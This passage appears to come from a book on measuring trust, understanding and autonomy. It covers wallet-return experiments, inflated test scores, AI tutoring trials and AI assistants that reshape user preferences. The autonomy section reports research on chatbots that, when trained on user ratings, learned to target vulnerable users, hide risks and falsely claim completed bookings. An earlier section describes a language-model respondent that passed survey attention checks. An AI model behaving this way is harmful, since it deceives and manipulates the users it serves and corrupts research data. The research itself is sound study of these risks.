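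On average, employees reported 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with money. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the team also tried a larger sum, and asked members of the public and academic economists to predict the American results:

| Money in the wallet | Reported in the three countries | Public's prediction for the US | Economists' prediction for the US |
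|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 73% | 69% |
| $13.45 | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| $94.15 | 72% | 55% | 66% |

Neither group expected honesty to rise with the amount of money. Cohn and colleagues think that keeping a fuller wallet feels more like stealing, and people in their surveys agreed.

The share of wallets that employees reported by email ranged from 14 to 76 per cent across countries. Switzerland and Norway had the highest rates and China and Morocco the lowest, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas. Ethics Unwrapped also suggests that the method may have encouraged honesty, because the employee had just watched someone else hand in a wallet. A more serious doubt is whether writing an email is an equally natural response everywhere. Tannenbaum and colleagues checked for differences in email use and found them unlikely to explain the results. But in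 a Chinese replication published in the journal PNAS in 2023, researchers also went back for the wallets and found that employees had kept many of them safe without writing to anyone, which made China look much more honest.

Tannenbaum and colleagues used the wallets to check several survey measures of social capital. Countries where more people answer the standard trust question by saying that most people can be trusted also had clearly higher rates of reported wallets. A similar question from another survey, which asks how far people assume that others "have only the best intentions", did not meaningfully predict the results. Its wording is stricter, since someone can expect a bank clerk to return a wallet without thinking that he has only good intentions. Without the wallet data, a researcher could hardly have known which question would be the better predictor.

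Returning a wallet is a sign of trustworthiness, so this result fits the Harvard one. Glaeser and colleagues had suggested that the question might be a good guide to how trustworthy a society is, even if it is a poor guide to how much one person trusts. However, the wallet experiment tested countries at roughly one time, and its results were compared with survey scores that combined answers from several decades. A question can rank countries well and still be misleading about whether trust is rising or falling within one of them. That matters for the United States, where people born after 1959 were about 21 percentage points less likely to give the trusting answer than those born before 1915, after allowing for differences such as education and income. There is no wallet experiment from 1950 to show whether honesty has fallen too.

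### Trust that people deserve

Trust is useful only when the people trusted deserve it, so a higher trust score is not always good news. *Warranted trust* is trust that matches how trustworthy others are.

Suppose buying a used phone from a stranger brings a benefit of £20 if he is honest and a loss of £30 if he isn't. The purchase is worth the risk if more than 30/(20 + 30), or 60 per cent, of sellers are honest. In a town where only half are honest, residents who know this don't buy. If an advertising campaign convinces them that 70 per cent are honest, they start buying and lose an average of £5 each time, so the town's trust score rises while its residents become poorer. In another town, 80 per cent of sellers are honest but buyers believe that only half are, so they miss out on an average gain of £10 with each purchase they avoid. More trust would help the second town, but the survey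 question can't distinguish it from the first town before the campaign, because buyers in both believe that half of sellers are honest.

Low trust may also accurately reflect how others treat a person. Between 1972 and 1996, 16 per cent of Black Americans gave the trusting answer, compared with 44 per cent of white Americans. In the Harvard game, 59 per cent of pairs were of different races, but these pairs accounted for 11 of the 12 cases in which the recipient returned nothing. Senders from less educated families also got back less, on average, than they sent. The numbers in the game are small, but they suggest that the same stranger may be less trustworthy towards some people than others.

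However, the campaign might make its own claim true by raising the share of honest sellers above 60 per cent. *Is Mistrust Self-Fulfilling?* (Sapienza and Zingales, 2009) found that people behaved less honestly when they saw that little was expected of them, and sellers may also behave better when buyers expect more. Researchers could test this by running the campaign in randomly chosen towns and sending in test buyers before and after. Surveying the residents would not be enough, because their reported trust would rise whether or not the sellers had improved.

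### AI interviewers and automated respondents

AI could remove some of the ambiguity in the trust question by making it easier to ask people what they meant. *Assessing the validity of generalized trust questions* describes a survey in which respondents said in their own words who had come to mind when they answered. Half had heard the usual wording, and the other half a version about people in their local area. Interviewers rarely ask such open-ended questions because someone has to read and classify thousands of replies, which a language model can now do cheaply.

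An AI interviewer like the one Park and colleagues used could go further by asking people what they meant. If a woman says that you can't be too careful, it could ask whether she was thinking of burglars or coworkers, what she expects would happen to a lost wallet, and whether she has ever lent money to someone she had just met. The Harvard results suggest that questions about past behaviour would be particularly useful. Researchers would still need to ask the standard question first, in its old wording, so that the follow-up questions didn't influence the answer and they could compare it with answers from earlier decades. They would also miss people who don't want to talk to a machine, and those people may be less trusting than average.

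Language models can also answer survey questions. Many surveys recruit paid participants online and use attention checks, such as an instruction to tick a particular box, to catch careless people and simple bots. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood reported that an automated respondent he had built with a language model passed 99.8 per cent of standard checks. It gave answers consistent with a made-up person's age, income and background. Each completed survey cost about 5 cents to produce and might earn a participant $1.50, so anyone who can get past a panel's registration has a financial reason to run hundreds of automated respondents. Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 false responses would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead in seven national polls before the 2024 American election.

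A small share of false answers can also distort a measure of trust. Suppose 36 per cent of real people give the trusting answer, and 5 per cent of the responses come from programs that always give it. The survey result will be 0.95 × 36 + 0.05 × 100 = 39.2 per cent. The 3.2-point error is larger than the usual margin of error for a survey of 1,500 people, which is about 2.4 points, so it would look like a real rise in trust. Recruiting more people from the same panel wouldn't remove this bias. The error would be hardest to spot if the programs imitated past survey results, because their answers would look normal while hiding any recent change.

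Better attention checks are unlikely to keep AI models out of online surveys for long, because a model can learn to answer any question that a person can answer on a screen. Checking participants' identities would stop one person from posing as hundreds, but not from letting a model fill in the form. Sending interviewers to randomly chosen addresses is much safer but much more expensive. Cheap AI interviews are therefore most useful where researchers already know that a person is answering, for example when an interviewer brings a tablet to the door.

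### What more data could fix

Most problems with the trust question are practical. Researchers can ask people whom they had in mind, separate what they expect of others from their willingness to take risks, and pay for in-person interviews to keep out automated answers. They can also compare the answers with behaviour. The diffuseness of trust is a less severe difficulty than it seemed. Trust consists of countless small dealings that nobody records, but tests with about 400 wallets per country were enough to reveal very large differences in honesty.

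Slow changes are harder to track. Suppose clerks in a country usually report half the wallets they receive. By the formula used earlier for small effects, detecting a fall of 5 percentage points would take about 1,600 wallets in each of the two years compared, which a statistical office could afford. Detecting a fall of 1 point would take 40,000 wallets in each year, and clerks would probably hear about the study long before it ended. Records of real transactions, such as repaid loans between strangers, could provide far larger samples, but only of people who were willing to lend.

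Data can't settle how much trust in strangers should count. Adjusting for the radius lowers South Korea's rank because the adjusted score gives less weight to trust among people who know one another. That weighting makes sense for someone studying trade between strangers. Someone who cares most about whether old people can rely on their neighbours might prefer to count the two kinds of trust equally, or to publish them separately.

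## Understanding and inflated test scores

A teacher can find out what a pupil understands without a survey, by setting a problem and watching the pupil try to solve it. This is why understanding looked like the easiest of the five goods to measure in the earlier table. But an exam covers only a small part of a subject, and people who know which part can raise the score without learning much of the rest.

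Suppose a year of school maths consists of 400 skills, and the exam tests 40 of them. A pupil who has mastered 200 skills can expect to get about 20 questions right, so her score of 50 per cent is a fair estimate of how much of the subject she knows. Her teacher has time to teach her 20 more skills, which will bring her to 55 per cent of the subject whichever ones he chooses. If he picks them at random from those she hasn't mastered, she can expect to score about 55 per cent. If he works out which skills are on the exam and teaches her the 20 she lacks, she will score 100 per cent.

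*Score inflation* is the part of a rise in scores that doesn't reflect greater knowledge of the subject. In the example, it is 45 of the 50 points. The teacher used *reallocation*, which means spending more time on what the exam covers and less on everything else. His pupil did learn 20 new skills, and the only mistake would be to assume that she knows the rest of the subject equally well. *Coaching* focuses on the form of the questions. If an exam always offers five possible answers, for example, pupils can learn to try each one in an equation instead of learning to solve it. *Cheating* also inflates scores, as when a teacher corrects her pupils' answer sheets.

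Some reallocation is desirable, since an exam can get schools to concentrate on what matters most. Whether it has gone too far depends partly on how much the neglected topics matter, and people disagree about that. But exams often cover the skills that are easiest to test. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* notes that when schools judged pupils only on simple skills, teachers did not spend time on more demanding thinking.

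### An old test in a new role

In 1990, Koretz, Linn and colleagues looked for inflated scores in a large, poor American school district by giving third-grade pupils a test that their teachers had not prepared them for (*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, 1991). The district's official test at the time was a multiple-choice test that the paper calls Test B. The researchers gave 840 pupils in 36 schools Test C, the multiple-choice test the district had used until 1986. The scores below are in school years, so 3.7 is the national average for the spring of third grade and a tenth of a point is about a month of schooling.

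| Year | Test | Who gave it | Maths score of the median school |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | C | The district | 4.25 |
| 1987 | B | The district | 3.7 |
| 1990 | B | The district | 4.3 |
| 1990 | C | The researchers | 3.83 |

Maths scores on the official test had risen by about six months since 1987, but scores on the old test, Test C, were about four months lower than in 1986. Some of that fall may not be lost knowledge, because Test C was the official test in 1986 and its scores were probably inflated then too.

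About 750 pupils took both Test B and Test C in 1990. In maths, the median pupil scored at the 67th percentile nationally on Test B but only at the 51st on Test C. The difference was much smaller in reading (42nd and 38th).

Pupils might have tried less hard on a test that didn't count. To check this, the researchers gave another group a second version of Test B, which also didn't count, and the scores were within two percentile points of the official ones. They also wrote a test with the same content as Test B but different kinds of question, and used two other districts to adjust for its difficulty. Pupils scored 15 percentile points lower on it in maths, so much of what they had learned seems to have been specific to the official test's format.

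*Source of Lake Wobegon* calls the evidence for inflation "less than abundant" and objects that neither the district studied nor its tests have been identified. The objection is fair when applied to a single study, since nobody can repeat the study without those details. But Koretz and colleagues had to promise anonymity to get any district to take part, and another district withdrew weeks before testing because it feared the political risk of being recognised.

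### Kentucky, Texas and Chicago

Later studies named the places and the tests, and most compared state results with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test. NAEP gives each pupil only a sample of its questions, so it can cover far more of the subject than an ordinary exam. It also produces no scores for individual pupils or schools, so teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for it.

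Kentucky promised its teachers money if results improved on a new state test. In a survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, teachers credited the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, RAND, 1998) found that maths scores had risen about four times as much on the state test as on NAEP.

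In Texas the gains were so large that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) found that fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations between 1994 and 1998, depending on the racial group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for the other groups, about as much as in the rest of the country. Fourth-grade maths scores on NAEP improved more in Texas than nationally, so some of the progress was real, but the gains on the state test were larger still.

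The two tests also showed different trends in inequality. On NAEP, the gap between Black and white pupils in Texas was large and growing slightly, while on the state test it was shrinking fast and by 1998 was only about half as wide. This may be partly because the state test was too easy to show how far ahead the best pupils were. Teachers in low-scoring schools, which many Black and Hispanic pupils attended, also reported more test preparation. An official who relied on the state test would have believed that a policy was helping these pupils catch up, when it may only have been drilling them for the test.

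Klein and colleagues also gave other tests to about 2,000 pupils in 20 Texas schools. Pupils who did well on the state maths test tended to do well on a different maths test a few weeks later, with a correlation of 0.46. But the correlation between the schools' average scores on the two tests was only 0.02. The schools weren't a representative sample, but for these 20, the state's results would have been almost useless for deciding which school taught maths best.

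Chicago was the first large American city to introduce a full system of rewards and penalties based on tests. From 1996 it held back pupils who failed and put low-scoring schools on probation. Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago* summarises research on whether the resulting gains in scores were real. The economist Brian Jacob found that reading and maths scores rose sharply compared with both earlier trends and other Midwestern cities. But among younger pupils, the policy did not improve results on a state exam that had no such consequences. Teachers also moved time away from science and social studies, and placed more pupils in special education.

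Jacob and the economist Steven Levitt searched the Chicago data for classrooms where cheating was likely, those where scores jumped one year and fell back the next and where many pupils had given the same unusual run of answers. They estimated that a teacher or administrator cheated in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year. In 2002 the district retested some of the suspected classrooms under supervision, and their scores fell by about a full grade level, while classrooms with large gains but no suspicious answers kept their gains.

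### What makes an audit test work

An *audit test* is a second test of the same subject that brings no reward to anyone who does well on it. In the example of the 400 skills, the coached pupil would score about 55 per cent on a new exam covering 40 skills chosen at random, and the gap between that and her official 100 would reveal the inflation. Researchers can therefore detect inflation without a perfect measure of knowledge, as long as they have one that teachers have had no reason to prepare for.

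Test C shows that a test's role matters more than its content. It was the official test until 1986 and a useful audit four years later, because teachers had stopped preparing pupils for it. Conversely, if a state began to pay schools for their audit results, teachers would study the audit test too, and scores on both tests would rise together.

An audit also fails if it misses the same skills as the official test. If both tests contain only standard calculations, pupils who have practised those calculations will do well on both, even if they can't tell which one a real problem needs. The tests can also differ too much. A low audit score may then mean only that the audit covers topics the school never promised to teach.

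*Using IRT DIF Methods to Evaluate the Validity of Score Gains* (Koretz and McCaffrey, 2005) explores looking for inflation within a single test by examining how the difficulty of particular questions changes relative to the rest. Such changes may be a sign of coaching, but they may also occur because pupils were taught those topics well, so an independent test remains stronger evidence of inflation.

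Finding a gap doesn't guarantee that anyone will correct it. In early 1998 experts recommended changes to Kentucky's system that would have delayed teachers' rewards by at least two years, according to Education Week (1998). Without the changes, they said, they would be "uncomfortable giving schools rewards and sanctions". Some educators feared that the programme would lose its credibility if rewards were delayed. The legislature replaced the test later that year.

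### More than recall

Even an honest test of all 400 skills might miss part of what people mean by understanding. A pupil can recite the rule that the area of a rectangle is its length times its width. She understands the rule better if she can use it to find the area of an L-shaped room. This is an example of *transfer*, which means using knowledge on an unfamiliar kind of problem. She should also be able to explain why multiplying gives the area, and to notice that a bathroom of 200 square metres must be a mistake.

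An examiner can test all of these, but preparation can spoil each test. Whether a question requires transfer depends on what the pupil has seen before. The L-shaped room is a new problem for a pupil who has seen only rectangles, but routine for one who practised ten such rooms last week. Pupils can memorise explanations or rehearse the form of a good one. A platform called Medly already uses AI to train British teenagers to write answers to science exam questions. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes a randomised trial of whether Medly raises their results. Spotting errors is easy to mark, because the examiner can plant a mistake in a worked solution, but pupils soon learn which mistakes examiners usually plant.

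### Practising with AI and working without it

AI adds another way for scores to rise without learning, because a pupil can hand in work that a machine has done. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. After a teacher had reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on set problems and then took a closed-book exam on very similar ones. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others used a plain chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, or a tutoring version that had the correct solutions and instructions to give hints instead of answers. The average scores follow from the estimates in the team's working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*:

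| | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutoring version | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The plain chatbot lowered exam scores by 17 per cent, and the tutoring version made no detectable difference. A school that judged the tools by practice scores would have concluded that both worked very well. Pupils with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutoring version thought they had done significantly better in the exam.

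The plain chatbot got the practice problems right only about half the time, but its mistakes don't seem to be the main reason for the harm. Bastani and colleagues think pupils relied on it too heavily, often just asking for the answer.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They gave online volunteers fraction problems, some with help from GPT-5, and then removed the help without warning. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, people who had used AI solved 71 per cent of the last three problems, compared with 77 per cent for those who had worked alone. Most of the AI users had used it mainly to get answers, and this group solved 65 per cent. Those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI, though they may have been more motivated to begin with. The test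 was also very short, and nobody earned more for a correct answer.

But other trials have found that AI helps. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, and let a randomly chosen half use AI. Those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI straight afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. They also wrote somewhat better essays without AI in the second week, and writing an essay is closer to a test of explanation. The few who had let AI do the writing handed in much better essays in the first week, but had lost that advantage by the second.

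Across 14 other studies that Contractor and Reyes reviewed, AI raised learning by 0.19 standard deviations on average. They also found six experiments that steered randomly chosen learners away from simply taking the AI's answers, and this raised later scores in four of them. Harm is therefore not inevitable, but students who are free to choose may still simply take the answers. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which uses millions of records from a commercial maths platform, concludes that after ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on problems and learned less from them.

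The largest trial, reported in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), covered 7,200 students. The researchers helped lecturers design AI tools for their own courses and chose at random which classes would get them first. Average scores in supervised exams without AI rose by 0.26 standard deviations across classes, though the true effect could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.51. Course evaluation ratings didn't improve, so a university that relied on student satisfaction would have missed the benefit.

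However, the exams were the courses' own, and the researchers left out classes whose assessments had changed much. When students said what they valued about the tools, nearly half mentioned practice and exam preparation. Some of the gain could therefore come from coaching, as in Texas, even though nobody cheated. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. Some of those gains could also come from coaching, since people have long paid tutors to teach them the tricks of such tests. Researchers could measure how much of the gain in either trial was broader learning by giving some of the students an unfamiliar test of the same material.

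### Could AI make understanding cheap to measure?

AI could also write such tests. Klein and colleagues suggested in 2000 that states replace fixed exams with computer tests that draw on thousands of questions. A language model can now write a new question for every pupil. If the exam in the earlier example drew 40 of the 400 skills at random for each pupil, the teacher could no longer gain by guessing what was on it. Teaching 20 more skills would raise the expected score by 5 points, whichever skills he chose.

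This would prevent reallocation within the subject, but it would not stop schools from neglecting other subjects. It would prevent coaching only if the questions really differed. If a program only put new numbers into the same few word problems, pupils could learn to answer them by rote. Different questions are also rarely equally hard, so examiners would have to try them out on real pupils before comparing pupils' scores.

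An oral exam can probe further, because the examiner can respond to what the student says. If a student explains correctly why multiplying gives the area of a rectangle, the examiner can ask what happens with a triangle, or claim something false and see whether the student objects. Few schools can afford to pay an examiner to spend half an hour with each student. In late 2025 Panos Ipeirotis, a professor at New York University, had an AI voice agent examine 36 students on their course projects, for a total of about $15. Most of the students found it more stressful than a written exam, but most also agreed that it tested what they really understood.

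Students' opinions are weak evidence, as the Turkish experiment showed. A better check would compare the AI's marks with those of experienced human examiners and with how well the same students solve unfamiliar problems months later. It would also have to test for bias against students who are nervous or speaking a second language.

If degrees depended on such exams, students would rehearse with the same AI models that examined them. That might do little harm if the questions varied enough, because the best way to prepare for unpredictable questions is to learn the subject. But some students would look for phrases the examiner rewards, and others would try to get answers through a hidden earpiece. The safest first use is an audit, in which a government has an AI examine a random sample of pupils in person each year and, as with NAEP, publishes no results for any pupil or school.

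## Autonomy when the evaluated system shapes preferences

People judge an AI assistant or a social media feed by their own preferences, and using it may change those preferences. A system can then earn a better rating by changing what its users want instead of giving them what they already wanted. A maths exam doesn't have this problem, because preparing pupils for it can't change which answers are correct.

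Suppose Ruth spends most evenings with friends. Under policy A, her AI assistant answers her questions and doesn't affect her social life. Under policy B, the company trains the assistant to keep her talking, and within a year she prefers it to her friends and has stopped seeing them. She would rate her life 6 out of 10 under A and 9 under B, but if someone had described her life under B to her beforehand, she would have rated it 3.

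| | Rated by the preferences she starts with | Rated by the preferences she ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 6 | 6 |
| Policy B | 3 | 9 |

Ruth's earlier preferences favour A, her later ones favour B, and averaging the two sets of scores gives A and B 6 each. Her scores changed because she wants different things, not because she is lying or using the scale differently. A company that surveys its users after a year would see only the 9. Even an observer who knew everything about both lives would have to decide whether to use her earlier or later preferences, so more information would not remove the difficulty.

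### Endorsement, history and options

*Autonomy* means, roughly, governing one's own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes it as essentially contested, a term from Gallie. The main accounts disagree about whether Ruth is autonomous.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that people act freely when they endorse the desires that move them. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes she didn't is failing to govern herself when she smokes. Ruth wants to talk to her assistant and is glad that she does, so on this account she is autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that an addict who doesn't object to his addiction would also be autonomous, because the account ignores where desires come from. Gerald Dworkin, who defended a similar view, added that the endorsement must not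 itself result from the wrong kind of influence by other people.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, John Christman tests a desire by its history, asking whether a person would reject it if she reflected on how she came to have it. Ruth's desire fails this test if she would be appalled to learn why the company trained her assistant as it did, and passes if she wouldn't mind.

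But the influence that shaped a person's preferences may also have shaped her reflection on them. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* imagines a woman whose upbringing taught her that women should be subordinate to men, and who thinks, on reflection, that she leads a good life. If she examines the values behind that judgement, the same doubt arises about the values she uses to examine them. Christman (2020), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, replies that his conditions are strict and that victims of oppression may not meet them, since oppression can prevent real reflection. That is reasonable, but it means someone else has to judge whether her reflection was real.

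Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that autonomy also requires an adequate range of options. He imagined a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food to survive, and can decide little more than when to eat and sleep. The man may endorse all these choices, but he has almost no control over his life. Ruth could also lack adequate options if her friends have stopped inviting her out. An interviewer could count her remaining friends without relying on what she now wants, although deciding which options matter requires a value judgement.

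### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster's essay *Sour grapes* (2010), first published in 1982, uses the fable against utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, because he no longer wants them. The fox has an *adaptive preference*, one that has adjusted to what is available. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster meant an unconscious change that relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

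In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in a dry part of southern India who had no reliable clean water. They didn't protest until a government programme encouraged them to question their situation. They then became much more dissatisfied and demanded water and electricity. A satisfaction survey would have made the programme look like a failure. Nussbaum concluded that governments should look instead at people's *capabilities*, meaning what they are able to do and be, such as being healthy or taking part in politics.

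Critics including Uma Narayan and Serene Khader object that outsiders are too quick to see a damaged preference where a woman has made a sensible bargain. A woman who wears a veil may know exactly what she gives up and what she gains, such as her family's support. Adapting one's preferences can also be good for a person. A runner who loses a leg and comes to love chess is better off than one who spends his life wishing he could run.

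Researchers can sometimes tell a bargain from an adaptive preference by offering a better option. If the woman could keep her family's support without the veil and took it off at once, she had been making a bargain. If she kept it on, researchers couldn't tell from her choice alone whether she valued it for its own sake or her preferences had adapted too deeply for a new option to change them.

The Indian programme changed preferences too, and most people would approve of the change. An evaluator therefore can't solve the problem by counting every change of preference as harm.

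### Reward functions that an AI can influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, express the problem mathematically. In the usual model, a reward function R(s, a, s′) scores an action *a* that takes the world from state *s* to state *s′*, and the AI acts to maximise the total score. They replace this function with R<sub>θ</sub>(s, a, s′), where θ stands for everything in a person's mind that affects her evaluation, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Because the AI's actions can change θ as well as the world, designers must choose which θ to use when scoring those actions.

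In one example, a system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first conspiracy video it shows him scores −100 because he objects to it, and each later one scores +100 because he now wants to see it. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total for converting him is positive from the third video on. Similarly, if Ruth's preferences change after one year, policy B scores 3 + 9(n − 1) over n years and policy A scores 6n, so B scores higher over any period longer than two years.

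Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable. Bob could be a teenager who hates his first piano lesson but loves later ones. The numbers alone may not show whether the system has helped him or manipulated him.

They compare eight objectives, and each of them fails in some cases:

| Objective | Whose preferences do the scoring | Where it fails |
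|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Changing her early can pay off later |
| Final | Those she ends up with | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial | Those she starts with | The system may stop her changing her mind |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have developed without the system | It gives up on helping her develop better ones |
| Constrained real-time | Her current ones, but the system may not alter how they develop | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
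| Myopic | Her current ones, looking one step ahead | Some influence, such as clickbait, pays off at once |
| Privileged | One set that the designers consider correct | The designers must take sides about values |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have, none of which may rate the result worse than inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

The initial objective can also lead people into lives they would dislike. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he would hate being one. A system that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there. For Ruth, the ParetoUD objective rules out policy B because B scores 3 instead of 6 under her earlier preferences, but the same rule would block the piano lessons.

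Several common training methods resemble the first two objectives. Recommender systems that learn from clicks use people's preferences at the moment of clicking. Training a chatbot on human ratings is closer to the final objective, because people rate an answer after reading it, when any flattery in it may already have influenced them.

Planning further ahead can remove a system's incentive to use clickbait, but it can also create an incentive to change people's preferences. For simple cases in which a person's preferences can change only once, Carroll and colleagues prove that a real-time system planning far enough ahead will always change them if the new preferences allow a higher average score than the old ones ever could.

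These examples are small and invented, so they prove that each objective can fail but not that it often does. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a complete theory of whose preferences should count.

### Evidence from social media and chatbots

The best evidence about social media mostly concerns people who use it more than they want to. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Participants who were given the option to set limits on their own apps cut their use of social media and similar apps by about 16 per cent. Others were paid to use these apps less and continued to do so after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly a habit. The researchers estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent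 of social media use.

These users resemble Frankfurt's reluctant smoker. Their behaviour differs from what they say they want, so researchers can detect the gap by asking them. Ruth's case is harder to detect because she has stopped wanting anything else.

There is less evidence that feeds change what people value. In 2023 the political scientist Andrew Guess and colleagues reported an experiment in which some Facebook and Instagram users saw posts in chronological order instead of the usual ranking. After three months they had spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes hadn't detectably changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but three months is short, and the experiment, like the deactivation experiments, couldn't show how ranked feeds affect a whole society.

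Chatbots can adapt to each person much more closely. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models to get a thumbs-up from simulated users. In conversations resembling therapy, some users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for giving it. Even when only 2 per cent of users were like this, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing none with such a user. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no change.

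In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and the chatbot learned to leave out the risks so that more of them would do it. This is closer to shaping preferences, although the researchers call the setup unrealistic.

Attempts to prevent such behaviour only partly worked. One chatbot learned to tell users that it had booked their tickets when the booking had failed. The team then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The false claims stopped, but the chatbot began to discourage users from making the trip. Adding general safety examples to the training data did little to improve the therapy conversations, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests.

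The team designed some of its simulated users to reward bad answers, so the experiments can't show how many real people would. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), a team led from Anthropic, had one of the company's models classify 1.5 million real conversations with its assistant Claude from a week of December 2025. Transcripts rarely reveal what people value, so the researchers looked for the *potential* for harm. They asked whether a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, or whether the person was handing moral judgements or personal decisions over to the AI.

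Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. Some people had the AI write their romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word.

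The rates are uncertain, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise. The model's classifications were within one level of human ratings over 95 per cent of the time, but this is a weak check for such rare events because the scale has only four levels.

They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. It is unclear whether users liked being told what to do or liked something else about these conversations, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. Either way, a company that trained its assistant directly on such ratings could be rewarding it for weakening people's autonomy. Anthropic's own preference model, which scores answers during training, did better. On 360 test prompts, choosing its highest-scoring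 answers neither substantially raised nor lowered the share of answers that encouraged dependence.

Developers can also test assistants directly. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) uses simulated requests to test six behaviours that support people's control over their own lives. The assistants tested gave low to moderate support. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulating users' values, so someone who cares most about that behaviour would rank them last. In October 2025 the MIT Media Lab's *Towards Open Benchmarks for Human Flourishing with AI* project brought together 80 experts to design broader tests, which also cover learning and relationships. Such tests measure an assistant's behaviour, but researchers would have to follow its users to learn how their preferences change.

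### Which Ruth should the evaluator ask?

An evaluator could record people's preferences before they start using a system. Ruth's record would show that she once valued her evenings with friends. But if the company had to follow that record forever, it would have to ignore any later change of mind, even one she had good reasons for. It is more useful to compare the record with her later preferences and, if they differ, find out why. Someone who has talked to an assistant since the age of five, though, had no adult preferences beforehand for an evaluator to record.

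Evaluators can also compare users with people who don't have the system. Suppose that after a year, 30 per cent of people with Ruth's assistant prefer to spend their evenings alone, compared with 10 per cent of a randomly chosen group without it. The assistant has then changed the preferences of at least 20 per cent of its users, but the comparison doesn't show whether the change was good for them. It also becomes less informative as more people use the assistant, because people without it, like the students caught in a collective trap, are still affected by those who use it.

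Later regret is an incomplete test of whether an AI has undermined someone's autonomy, because people can regret only what they recognise as a mistake. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent messages written by the AI and then told it things like "it wasn't me". Conversations with signs of such regretted actions got much lower ratings than average. But conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs got higher ratings than average, and most of the people who acted on such beliefs expressed no regret. Measuring regret therefore detects influence only after it has worn off. A company that rewarded its assistant for reducing regret might also teach it to talk people out of their doubts.

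The most promising remedy is to put Christman's test into practice by asking people again after informed reflection. Ruth could spend a month without the assistant, learn what the company had trained it to do, and see how similar people without it spend their evenings. If she still preferred her new life, that would be better evidence than her original 9. An interviewer could influence her answer, so researchers should compare results from several interviewers, as with the AI mediators described earlier. Still, a month may be too short to rebuild a friendship, and she may choose the assistant because she has few alternatives left.

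An auditor can check facts that don't depend on Ruth's preferences, such as whether the assistant told her the truth, how many friends she still sees and how easily she could stop using it. The assistant can't change these facts by persuading her that they don't matter. It could still persuade her to vote against paying for the audit, and if most voters used similar assistants, the public might gradually stop asking for audits. Governments could reduce that risk by choosing the measures before companies release an assistant and requiring them to keep publishing the results even if users lose interest.

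## Quality that buyers cannot verify

A government that pays for an audit of AI assistants may be unable to tell whether the auditors did a good job, even though somebody else knows. Homeowners have the same problem with boiler repairs, and patients with operations.

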